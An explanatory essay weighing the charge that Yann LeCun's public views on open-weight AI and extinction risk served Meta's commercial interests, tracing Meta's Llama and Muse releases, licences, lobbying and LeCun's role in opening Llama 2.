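# The charge that Yann LeCun's views on open AI models and AI risk served Meta's business

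## What is the charge, and who has made it?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In 2013 he founded FAIR, the fundamental AI research laboratory of Facebook (now Meta), and he was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. When news of his planned departure broke, Smith (2025) noted in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that he was also a professor at New York University.

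While at Meta, LeCun argued that fears of human extinction from AI were preposterous, and that companies should release their AI models openly. Critics pointed out that both opinions suited his employer, which gave its models away while its rivals sold access to theirs. Some meant only that listeners should bear his job in mind. Others suspected that his job had biased his judgement, or that he was speaking for the company.

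Meta gave away the weights of its models, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that govern its behaviour. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with open weights. Meta first released Llama, its family of language models, in February 2023 to selected researchers only, but it soon leaked in full. Llama 2 followed that July, free for research and commercial use. Meta called it "open source", a term for software or AI that anyone may use, study, change and share. Llama's licence doesn't meet that definition, and Meta kept the training data closed. Fast Company Middle East attributed complaints about this gap to "purists". LeCun used the term as loosely as Meta did, generally to mean open weights.

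### LeCun's two views

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In June 2023 LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) contrasted this remark with the worries of business leaders. That same week, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reported his remarks at a Meta press event in Paris. There he was rejecting a narrower scenario, in which engineers accidentally build a superintelligent system that escapes before anyone notices.

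LeCun gave his reasons most fully to TIME in January 2024. He said people wrongly assume that an intelligent system will want to take control, when even among humans the cleverest are seldom the ones who want to be in charge. He argued that evolution gave the urge to dominate to social species with a hierarchy, and not to orangutans, which live alone. In his view, a machine would have that urge only if someone built it in. "We set their goals", he said of AI systems, and he argued that nobody would buy one that wanted to rule.

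The interviewer asked LeCun about a person who deliberately gives an AI the goal of dominating. LeCun answered "my good AI against your bad AI", with the good systems acting as police or armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if everyone had the models. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons, yet the police still have their legal monopoly. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI was. This was a weak reply that left the objection mostly unanswered.

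LeCun also made an engineering argument when he spoke to The Hub before a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. He compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which nobody could have worked out in 1930, before the turbojet existed. He argued that human-level AI will arrive gradually and that engineers will test and correct each version. If they cannot make it safe, he said, they will not build it, just as governments and companies gave up on nuclear-powered cars. This argument depends more than his others on companies, including Meta, acting responsibly.

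LeCun told TIME that AI platforms should be open because people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and a few firms on the American West Coast cannot serve every language and culture. Wikipedia works because people everywhere write it, he said, and they would help train an AI system too, but only if the platform were open. He compared AI to the press, which he said has to be diverse for democracy to work. In March 2024 he went further on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), calling the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

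He did not deny that criminals could download open models. He said a RAND Corporation report had found that current systems gave no real help to someone planning a bioweapon. He allowed that future systems were "a different story", but he expected that if everyone had the technology, progress would be faster and the well-intentioned majority would stay ahead.

LeCun thought fear of extinction was what was most likely to hand AI to a few firms. He wrote in an October 2023 post that if the "fear-mongering" succeeded, the result would be a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) quoted the post at the height of the row.

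### How the views could help Meta

Meta benefits directly from openness. Billy Perrigo, who had conducted the TIME interview, wrote in February 2024 that giving Llama away had helped Meta's share price, drawn AI talent and put unwelcome pressure on rivals' businesses. When Meta's chief scientist says publicly that democracy needs openness, he gives that strategy good publicity.

LeCun's dismissal of existential risk helps Meta less directly. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so the obvious first precaution for a government that takes extinction seriously is to stop companies from releasing the weights of powerful models. Such a rule would barely affect OpenAI or Google, which kept their best weights to themselves, but would forbid what Meta was doing. Restrictions were a real possibility. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to ask whether its handling of Llama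 had been irresponsible. Robert Wright (2024) pointed out in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief* that a report commissioned by the State Department had recommended in early 2024 that the government "urgently explore" ways to restrict powerful open models.

Meta's spokesmen made a similar argument. In July 2023, just after the company announced Llama 2, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told the BBC that many warnings about existential risk concerned "models that don't currently exist" (Fortune, 2023). Clegg's claim is weaker than LeCun's, because one can accept that today's models are harmless and still worry about the next ones.

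The indirect benefit is limited, though, because extinction is only one reason to restrict open weights. Wright listed others, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on the financial system and the blinding of satellites, none of which requires an AI that seeks power. Even if every legislator were persuaded that AI takeover was a fantasy, they could still restrict open weights for these other reasons.

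### Three versions, and the people behind them

The mildest version of the charge is that LeCun had a conflict of interest, because he stood to gain from a judgement he was giving, whether or not the gain swayed him. His senior post at Meta, which had a large stake in the answer, is enough to establish this. The conflict is a reason to give his word alone less weight, but it does not weaken his arguments, and listeners should judge those instead. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his own public case for open AI in August 2026, critics saw it as self-serving. Yet one of them, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI.

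A stronger version of the charge is that LeCun engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that he sincerely holds his views but reached them partly because they were convenient. Under this version, he would have believed something else had he worked elsewhere. The harshest version is that he says what suits Meta without believing it.

All three versions of the charge appear in the record, mostly in passing. Some of the earliest examples are comments from April 2023 on a web forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, where readers were discussing LeCun's arguments on Twitter. Two of them suggested motivated reasoning, citing the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to make a man understand something when "his salary depends on his not understanding it". Another commenter made the harsher charge, guessing that LeCun wrote his posts partly for Facebook's personnel department.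 Someone objected that a man under that pressure "could simply not speak at all", and that nobody at Meta was likely to be ordering him to spend so much time ridiculing his opponents, which looked more like a personal grudge. The first commenter partly agreed, but thought the pressure might still affect LeCun in the middle of an argument, when he met a point he could not answer and did not dare to concede.

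The objection is a good one, and LeCun's other opinions strengthen it. Also in June 2023, he told The Hub that large language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. Meta's flagship product, Llama, is a large language model, and a scientist who says only what suits his employer does not usually criticize its flagship product this way.

In the press, Jeremy Kahn came closest to making the charge. After describing LeCun's belief that the companies calling for AI licences wanted to crush open-source competition, Kahn added that it was "probably no coincidence" that Meta had "planted its flag firmly in the open-source camp". He linked LeCun's views to Meta's position but did not say which led to the other.

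Other journalists were no more precise. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* found it odd to hear a Meta scientist warn against control by West Coast companies, and supposed that "the irony is not lost on LeCun". In October 2023 LeCun told the Financial Times that rival firms wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning that they wanted to shape the rules governing them to their own advantage. Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* turned that suspicion on LeCun, treating his modest view of AI's powers as a "strategy to dissuade regulators from cracking down". A year later he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", and the headline of PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* called this the attitude to expect from "any company with so much skin in the AI game". The article itself barely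 returns to the point, moving on to Elon Musk, housecats and artists' worries.

A psychologist on another forum had used the same metaphor. Baffled that so able a scientist could be so dismissive, the psychologist asked whether this was motivated reasoning and whether LeCun had too much "skin in the AI game" to be critical. But the psychologist also noted that many other leading researchers and AI company chiefs have a similar stake and say openly that they fear extinction. That would be a strong reply to the charge if all of them had a financial interest in the same position. LeCun thought they did not, because companies with closed models stood to gain from the fear.

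One comment, on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, concerns only openness. The Initiative maintains the standard definition of "open source", and a contributor to the thread *Case-in-Point* accused Meta of trying to capture the term, naming LeCun among the French staff who were "doubling down" on it. The contributor did not think it a coincidence that Meta was increasing its lobbying in Brussels at the time, or that the draft of the EU's AI Act then exempted "open source" models from some of its duties. This is the most specific of the allegations, because the contributor identified a legal benefit and how Meta might obtain it. However, it is based on timing, and it concerns Meta's use of the term more than LeCun's beliefs.

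LeCun's best-known opponents do not seem to have attributed his views to his pay. Bengio told Business Insider in November 2023 that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to offer reassurance without strong evidence. According to VentureBeat, the two men argued on Facebook about whether powerful AI resembles a weapon and whether anyone knows how to make it safe. The physicist Max Tegmark, LeCun's opponent in the Toronto debate, complained to The Hub of "denialism" and said that companies always ask to regulate themselves, as tobacco firms had. But when asked about LeCun directly, he talked about what rats can and cannot do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for longer than most, did bring up LeCun's employer on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun had accused him of frightening teenagers, and Yudkowsky retorted by pointing to what Facebook had done to teenagers'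 mental health. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who describes himself as a longstanding critic, faulted LeCun's "arrogance and certitude" in January 2026 but credited his "commitment to science". Marcus mostly took LeCun's side in his quarrel with Meta. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who has also debated LeCun, is not known to have made any accusation about money.

Bengio's 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* came closest to the subject, though it does not mention LeCun. Bengio asked people on both sides, himself included, to watch for "confirmation or self-serving biases". He mainly described a bias that protects self-image. It hurts researchers to think that their life's work may do great harm, so they find reasons not to think it. If that bias influenced LeCun, it would have done so equally had he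 worked at a university and owned no Meta shares.

LeCun has argued that good people will always have more resources than bad ones, and so will have the better AI. In a video posted in June 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton vs Yann LeCun* (2025), Hinton said the two had never settled this. He had asked LeCun whether Mark Zuckerberg was "a good guy", and LeCun had said that he was. Hinton disagreed, citing Zuckerberg's closeness to Donald Trump and events at Meta. His criticism is of LeCun's judgement of people, on which the argument depends, and does not rely on Meta having paid LeCun.

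The charge is widespread but thinly supported. People make it in passing in the press and in forum comments, and none of these accusers compared LeCun's statements with Meta's decisions to see which came first.

### Three explanations of the match

LeCun's views plainly coincided with Meta's interest in 2023 and 2024. This could have come about in at least three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

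LeCun's job at Meta may have shaped his views. If it did, he should have expressed different views before he joined in 2013, or at least before Meta had models to give away. His views should also have changed when Meta's interests changed, and become less firm after he left. The last test is weak, because people rarely abandon a position they have defended in public for years, and because LeCun went on to found a company with interests of its own.

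Meta may instead have hired and kept someone whose views already suited it. In that case, LeCun's opinions should look much the same before, during and after his time there, while how much the company listened to him should vary. Even if nobody changed their beliefs, the public still gets a skewed sample of opinion, because a scientist who agrees with a very large company can speak from a very large platform, and an equally able one who disagrees has to find another.

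It is also possible that LeCun shaped Meta's policy. If so, there should be evidence that he pressed for openness inside the company before it became policy, against colleagues who resisted, and the policy should have weakened as he lost influence. Perrigo wrote that Meta's commitment to openness came under LeCun's "spiritual leadership", and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported in 2026 LeCun's account of weekly debates among Meta's leaders over whether to open Llama 2. This explanation fits openness much better than existential risk, because Meta hardly needed a scientist's advice to see that talk of extinction was bad for business.

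The explanations can overlap, and the one that accounts for LeCun's views on openness may differ from the one that accounts for his views on extinction. Only the first explanation supports the accusation of motivated reasoning, but the conflict of interest exists whichever explanation is right.

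## What did Meta gain from releasing its models?

In July 2024, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. It explains why openness is good for the world and, under an explicit heading, why it is good for Meta.

### Zuckerberg's reasons

Zuckerberg's first argument was independence. Meta needs good AI models for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and a rival that owned the best ones could decide what Meta was allowed to build. Zuckerberg felt Apple had already put Meta in this position. Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones, and he complained that Apple taxes developers, applies arbitrary rules and blocks features that Meta wants to ship. This is a good reason for Meta to have its own model, but it doesn't explain why Meta released Llama instead of keeping it private.

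Zuckerberg also argued that Meta would benefit from the ecosystem around an open model. A model is much more useful when other people have written tools for it, found ways to run it cheaply and tuned their chips to it, and they only do that work for a model that many companies use. If Meta were Llama's only user, Zuckerberg wrote, Llama would do no better than the closed versions of the Unix operating system, which mostly lost out to the free Linux. Meta had taken the same approach with hardware when it published the designs of its servers and data centres. Suppliers standardized on them, and by Zuckerberg's account the company saved billions of dollars.

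He also thought Meta gave up little by releasing a model, because AI was so competitive that rivals would soon match any one model. That was a fair description of Meta's position in mid-2024, when it was catching up with the leaders, but a company with a long lead would give up much more.

Finally, Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so a free Llama did not undercut its revenue the way a free GPT-4 would have undercut OpenAI's. He added that this was one reason closed companies lobbied governments against open source, a suspicion LeCun had also voiced. But the same reasoning applies to Meta, whose savings can explain why it would not want restrictions.

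Zuckerberg had been telling investors much the same on earnings calls for over a year. In April 2023 he said that Meta, unlike some of its rivals, had no cloud computing service to sell, so it benefited if the whole industry adopted and improved its tools. In February 2024 he added that openness helped Meta recruit, because researchers and developers like it, and that Meta gave up little by being open, because turning a model into a product takes a lot of further work.

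### Why a free model can pay

Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other or the profit made from it. For example, cheap petrol is good for companies that sell cars. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in a 2002 essay that smart technology companies therefore try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible.

AI models complement Meta's advertising business. Meta uses them to choose what people see, help advertisers make and place their ads, and run its assistant. If models become cheaper to run, each of these becomes more profitable. Cheap models also help people make more posts and videos, and Meta can sell advertising beside them.

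The following figures are invented. Suppose an advertising company spends $10 billion a year on running its model and could make $300 million a year in profit by selling access to it. It gives the model away instead and so gives up the $300 million, but outside engineers find ways to run the model 5% more cheaply. Now suppose a second company's main business is selling access to its model. It spends $4 billion a year on running the model and would lose $3 billion in profit if customers could download it for free.

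| Invented figures, per year | Advertising company | Company that sells access |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Saving if outsiders make it 5% cheaper to run | $500 million | $200 million |
| Profit lost by giving it away | $300 million | $3 billion |
| Result | Gain of $200 million | Loss of $2.8 billion |

The advertising company gains from releasing its model if outsiders cut its running costs by more than 3%, while the other company would need a 75% cut. The two will therefore reach opposite conclusions about openness, even if their models are equally good and their scientists equally sincere.

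Zuckerberg made a rougher version of this calculation in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, and that if openness made that spending 10% more efficient, the company would save billions or tens of billions. His spending figure now looks low, since RTTNews reported in April 2026 that Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion in capital expenditure on AI for that year alone.

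David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta before he became a critic of open release, called the outsiders' contribution "free labor". This is accurate but incomplete, because the outsiders also got a free model that Meta had spent a great deal to train.

The 5% is the weak point in the calculation, because Meta can credit the release only with improvements that nobody would have made otherwise. Engineers who find a cheaper way to run one company's open model often find that it works on others, so Meta could have kept Llama closed and copied much of what people did with its competitors' open models. Zuckerberg would presumably reply with his Unix argument, that improvements best fit the model everybody uses. Nobody outside Meta can say how much the company saved.

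### What Meta held back

Meta released Llama on stricter terms for the largest companies. Under the Llama 2 licence of July 2023, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. Very few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. The licence also forbade users to improve other language models with Llama 2's output. These terms are easier to explain as a way to get outside help without strengthening Meta's largest rivals than as a way to give everyone the technology.

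Meta also wanted money from the companies that host Llama, running it on their own computers and charging customers to use it. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that if firms such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama, Meta should get a portion of the revenue, though he did not expect a large sum in the near term. A court filing that became public in March 2025 confirmed that Meta received a share of some hosts' revenue, but it did not include their names or the amounts. The filing was part of a copyright suit against Meta by the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors.

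The 2024 letter's sentence about Meta's business model was true of nearly all of Meta's income, but Meta did earn some money when other companies sold access to Llama. This is consistent with the case that openness suited Meta, since the company gained both from cheaper AI and from a share of other companies' sales.

### The case Meta took to governments

All these gains depended on Meta being allowed to keep releasing weights, which was in some doubt in 2024. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. In Washington, the ENFORCE Act would have made it easier for the government to control AI exports. Time pointed out that both bills would limit what companies like Meta could release, and called Zuckerberg's letter "a deft political move". Meta had opposed SB 1047 in a June letter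 to its author, arguing that it would deter companies from releasing open models by holding them responsible for what other people did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September.

Meta then appealed increasingly to national rivalry. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (November 2024), it argued that open models would help the United States keep its "technological edge" while spreading access to AI around the world. It paid Axios to run an advertisement, *AI for all*, which promoted open source as a way for American workers and businesses to prosper and mentioned that people had downloaded Llama more than a billion times. In early 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on the most severe risks. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms and policies, noted that Meta presented open-sourcing in the framework as essential to American leadership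 rather than as a choice.

The same framework let Meta withhold a model that would make a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. Zuckerberg had similarly told Patel in 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything and would hold a model back if releasing it seemed irresponsible. Meta's public campaign was much less guarded, so anyone who heard only the campaign had reason to feel misled by what came next.

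### Meta closes its best model

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in a letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Fortune (2025) compared this with his statement a year earlier that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". In the letter he gave safety as the reason for caution. On a call with investors the same day, he added that some models had become too large for most outsiders to use, and that Meta had to ask whether releasing them would mainly help its competitors. He had dismissed the worry about helping competitors a year earlier.

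Meta's position had changed. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun had left by the time the division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The model's weights were closed, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported.

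Wang gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. According to Particle News's summary of his Bloomberg interview, he said that tests early in the model's training had pointed to elevated risks, including biological ones, and that Meta's old approach to openness no longer suited its most advanced models. But Meta also planned to charge for the model. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, described the change of direction as a turn towards models that Meta "could keep proprietary and charge users for access". In August 2026 Meta launched Muse Code, a programming assistant that runs on an updated model, Muse Spark 1.2. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) gave the standard price as $1.25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $4.25 per million it produces.

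Meta was now selling access to its models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business. The safety reason may still have been genuine, since Meta had reserved the right to act on a finding of risk well before it had anything to sell. But the two motives are hard to tell apart because the risk emerged at about the same time as Meta began charging for access.

### Meta opens its models again

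Meta changed course again on August 10, five days after launching Muse Code, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. It also said that it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Glimmer came with the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no special terms for large competitors. The developer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta still did not publish everything used to make the model.

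Zuckerberg explained the decision in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He found it surprising that so many AI developers talk of "doom", and rejected the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. LeCun had said almost the same on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, and Zuckerberg was now making the argument months after LeCun had left Meta. Zuckerberg also called for humanity to keep control of superintelligence and promised that Meta's board would have the power to approve safety criteria for releases.

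Zuckerberg's other main reason was competition from China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were giving away models nearly as capable as the best American ones. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, quoted his view that restricting foreign open models would not work and that the government should remove the "hurdles" facing American ones. Zuckerberg also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign models race ahead. The federal government had recently arranged to examine leading models for up to a month before their release, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, presented his recommendations as an alternative to this screening.

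One of Zuckerberg's requests, which concerned distillation, was especially convenient for Meta. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one, so a company that is behind has more to gain from it than a company that is ahead. Some American companies wanted the government to stop Chinese firms from distilling their models. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg defended the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's own Llama 2 licence had forbidden distillation, but the inconsistency is an old one, since Meta relaxed the rule in 2024.

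Journalists mostly saw the return to openness as a commercial move. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it wanted to reassure investors. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the move as one of a series of attempts to rescue a "struggling AI strategy". Neither reading rules out the reasons Zuckerberg gave. A company that has fallen behind in a market of closed models has an obvious incentive to compete on openness, and it may also be right that openness is good for America.

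Meta kept its promise about the weights a little over nine weeks after making it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on October 15. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it can run at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. On the day of release it worked with software from several outside projects and on chips from four manufacturers, the kind of ecosystem Zuckerberg had described in 2024. Chinese open models still beat it on one coding test in Meta's own comparison, where it scored 76.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85.

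Muse Spark Open's licence is less generous than Glimmer's. Developers can adapt the model and build it into their own software without paying. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). The Llama 2 licence's threshold of 700 million users kept out a handful of very large companies. The new threshold affects much smaller companies that could take customers from Meta's own paid service.

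Meta said that it had given the open version extra safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in its current framework. Such training offers limited protection in an open model, because people who have the weights can remove some of it. Meta may well have found that the biological risk was manageable, but it released the weights before publishing its full evaluation report, so outsiders could not read the full case for release beforehand.

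Three days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder and a stronger variant, neither of which it opened. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) described them as the company's most advanced models yet and as part of a push for subscription income outside advertising. Meta was giving away a small model and a version of its August model while charging for its newest.

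Suppose the advertising company in the earlier invented example now earns $1 billion a year from selling access to its models. If it gives away its best model, it loses that $1 billion to save $500 million. If it gives away its previous model instead, it might lose only $100 million in sales and still get most of the outside help. Selling the best model and releasing the older one could therefore be the most profitable arrangement.

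Meta's choices about which models to release, and when, fit its commercial advantage better than they fit a principle. It gave away its best models when it had little to lose, closed them when it began to sell access, and then opened the ones it could most easily spare. It has yet to release its best model while also charging for it, which would be much stronger evidence of principle. Zuckerberg's defenders can still fairly say that he never promised to release everything, that he kept his word about Muse Spark, and that a company with no belief in openness would not have given Glimmer such a permissive licence.

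## How did LeCun answer, and did he lead or follow Meta's policy?

LeCun seldom answered the charge directly. When interviewers raised Meta's interest in open models, he usually repeated his arguments for them or explained the company's business. His frankest answer appeared in TIME's *Yann LeCun* in 2023. The interviewer asked whether having been right about neural networks, after years of mockery, had made him surer of his other controversial opinions. LeCun brought up Meta himself, saying that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent", but that it also let him see people's motives from the inside, and that these differed from what outsiders supposed.

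In the first remark, LeCun admits the conflict of interest and grants that the suspicion of motivated reasoning has some basis. The second is harder to assess, because he didn't say what the real motives were. Someone inside a company knows more about it than its critics do, but may also think too well of his colleagues. LeCun was also answering a broader complaint than the one about AI, since he went on to reject the idea that nobody can work at Meta and be ethical.

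### How independent was he?

LeCun made his strongest claim to independence in December 2024, in the On With Kara Swisher episode *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source*. Swisher, a technology journalist, read out some of his posts about Donald Trump and Elon Musk, including one that called Trump a threat to democracy. She pointed out that Zuckerberg had just had dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. LeCun replied that he had "a very independent voice" at Meta and was "not doing corporate speech, as you can tell".

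Meta's communications department would not have asked for those posts, so they count against the harshest version of the charge, that LeCun said whatever suited Meta. They are weaker evidence that his views on openness and extinction risk were independent of Meta's interests, because he and the company agreed on those subjects.

His criticism of large language models is a better test. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that many people at Meta would have liked him to stop calling the models a dead end. Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, quoted him as saying that his "integrity as a scientist" would not allow it. He was leaving Meta by then, but he had said much the same to TIME in 2023, when Llama was new, calling language models an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines.

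LeCun also told Swisher that he did no policy work at Meta. He seems to have meant things like content rules and the company's relations with politicians, since he added that he talked to many governments about AI. But NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* records that he appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 to argue for the free exchange of "open source code, and trained models". He also signed a letter to President Biden objecting to the president's executive order on AI, and he opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Meta was fighting. He may have done all of this on his own behalf, but he was campaigning on the questions that mattered most to Meta's release of its models.

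In a 2024 social media exchange reported by Quartz, LeCun told one user that he was a scientist and not a business or product person. Musk joined in, saying LeCun was "just following orders", and LeCun answered that Musk did not seem to understand how research works. Senior researchers at a laboratory like FAIR largely choose their own problems, but that freedom does not make their opinions on regulation disinterested. LeCun also described himself to Swisher as "an executive at Meta", as well as a scientist and professor.

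LeCun spoke openly about what Meta stood to gain. When Lex Fridman asked on his podcast in 2024 how a company could make money from a model it gave away, LeCun gave the example of a pizza shop paying Meta for an assistant that takes orders over WhatsApp. He said Meta already had the customers, so releasing the underlying model did it no harm, and if outsiders built something useful on top, "we can just buy it from them". This explains Meta's interest but doesn't show whether that interest affected his own judgement. His January 2024 interview with TIME doesn't show this either. Asked whether openness would still be right as models approached human-level intelligence, he said "the first-order answer is yes" and returned to his case for cultural diversity.

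### The terms of 2013

LeCun's actions inside the company are a better defence. If he pressed for openness before Meta adopted it, he was not simply repeating the company's policy.

LeCun told Swisher and Heikkilä that he set Zuckerberg three conditions for joining Facebook in 2013: he would keep his post at New York University, he would not move to California, and the new laboratory would publish its research. He told Swisher that this included its code. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) says that LeCun asked about openness first, because "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas", and that Zuckerberg told him not to worry, since Facebook already open-sourced its platform software.

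All these versions come from LeCun, but later events support them. He kept his professorship, and FAIR published its work and released its code. Meta also released PyTorch, a set of programming tools for building AI systems, for free and later transferred it to the Linux Foundation. LeCun told Swisher that everyone in the industry except Google used PyTorch.

Zuckerberg's answer to LeCun's condition shows that Facebook already had a habit of sharing software, so LeCun did not have to persuade Zuckerberg to start. He joined a company that suited his views, which fits the explanation that Meta hired someone whose views were convenient at least as well as the explanation that he changed its policy. Their agreement covered papers and code, but it did not settle what Meta should do with an expensive model that competitors would want and criminals might misuse.

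### How Llama became open

That question came up a decade later, and LeCun's part in answering it was exaggerated when the story was retold. Landymore wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* that when Zuckerberg ordered LeCun to develop a language model, LeCun agreed on condition that it would be open source and free. Landymore was summarizing the Financial Times interview, in which Heikkilä wrote only that LeCun "insisted" on an open release.

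Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta's Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025) summarized a post in which LeCun said that he had never worked on Llama. He wrote that a small FAIR team in Paris built the first version and Meta's generative AI product group built the next three. He said his contribution was to push for the release of Llama 2. This account is hard to reconcile with the story that he made openness a condition of building the model.

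Another difficulty with the story is that Meta at first offered Llama only to researchers. If LeCun did insist on openness at the start, he did not get it, and he defended the restriction in public. He wrote on X that the last time Meta had offered everyone a language model, people "threw vitriol at our face". He was referring to Galactica, a FAIR model trained on scientific texts, which Meta withdrew in November 2022 after three days of criticism because it invented research papers and produced offensive answers.

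The New York Times (2023) described the arguments behind that first release, relying largely on unnamed insiders. About six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, LeCun warned Zuckerberg that Meta had to match the technology or Facebook and Instagram could become extinct. Zuckerberg told him he agreed. According to the newspaper, LeCun had always argued that openness would attract outside developers and improve Meta's technology much faster. But when the Paris team asked to release its model as open source, the legal and policy teams resisted. Jennifer Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that an open approach could draw the attention of regulators already targeting the company. Meta gave the model to 4,000 researchers and soon received more than 100,000 requests for it.

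The leak of that first model changed the argument by showing how many people wanted it. LeCun told Swisher that Meta's leaders then debated the next version for several months, in weekly two-hour meetings of about 40 people. In June 2026, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, he said that he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had argued hard for release. He said Zuckerberg ended the debate by announcing that Meta would open-source Llama 2 and adding, "Tell me how," French Tech Journal reported.

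These recollections come from one participant and flatter him, but they have some support. Goldman reported in 2024 that Joelle Pineau, then the head of FAIR, had also wanted a wide release. Goldman also reported that opponents objected that customers who got used to a free product might never pay for one, that a hacker might use the model, and that two earlier open releases had gone badly. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, confirmed to her that Zuckerberg had consulted people for, against and "in the middle". LeCun told much the same story while he worked for Meta as after he left, so he did not make it up after falling out with the company. The accounts name different allies, Pineau in one and Bosworth in the other, but both could have been on his side. The exact words Zuckerberg used to settle the matter come from LeCun's memory.

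LeCun's influence on the decision is harder to judge. Zuckerberg had good commercial reasons to release Llama 2, and LeCun appealed to some of them. According to Goldman, LeCun and Pineau believed that openness would make the model better, sooner and at lower cost, and it offered Meta a way to catch up with its rivals. In public, LeCun talked far more about democracy and the world's languages. This was not dishonest, since anyone who wants something on principle would be wise to argue for it to a chief executive on speed and cost. But Zuckerberg's agreement does not show that LeCun persuaded him of the principle. Even if LeCun had talked only about democracy, Zuckerberg could still have agreed because Meta was behind, the first model had already leaked, and developers were asking for the next one.

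The evidence indicates that LeCun argued for open models before Meta had decided to release them, against senior colleagues who had serious objections. On openness, then, he was not a spokesman defending a policy that others had made. It is impossible to know whether Meta would have released Llama 2 without him.

The opponents of release inside Meta worried about lawsuits, hackers, regulators and lost revenue. None of these accounts describes LeCun talking them out of a fear that AI would end humanity. The best evidence of what caused his views on extinction is when he first expressed them.

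### What he said before Llama

LeCun supported sharing research software six years before he joined Facebook, so Meta cannot have given him this opinion. *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun et al., 2007), which he co-wrote with 15 others, argued that the field was wasting much of its potential because researchers did not openly share the programs behind their algorithms.

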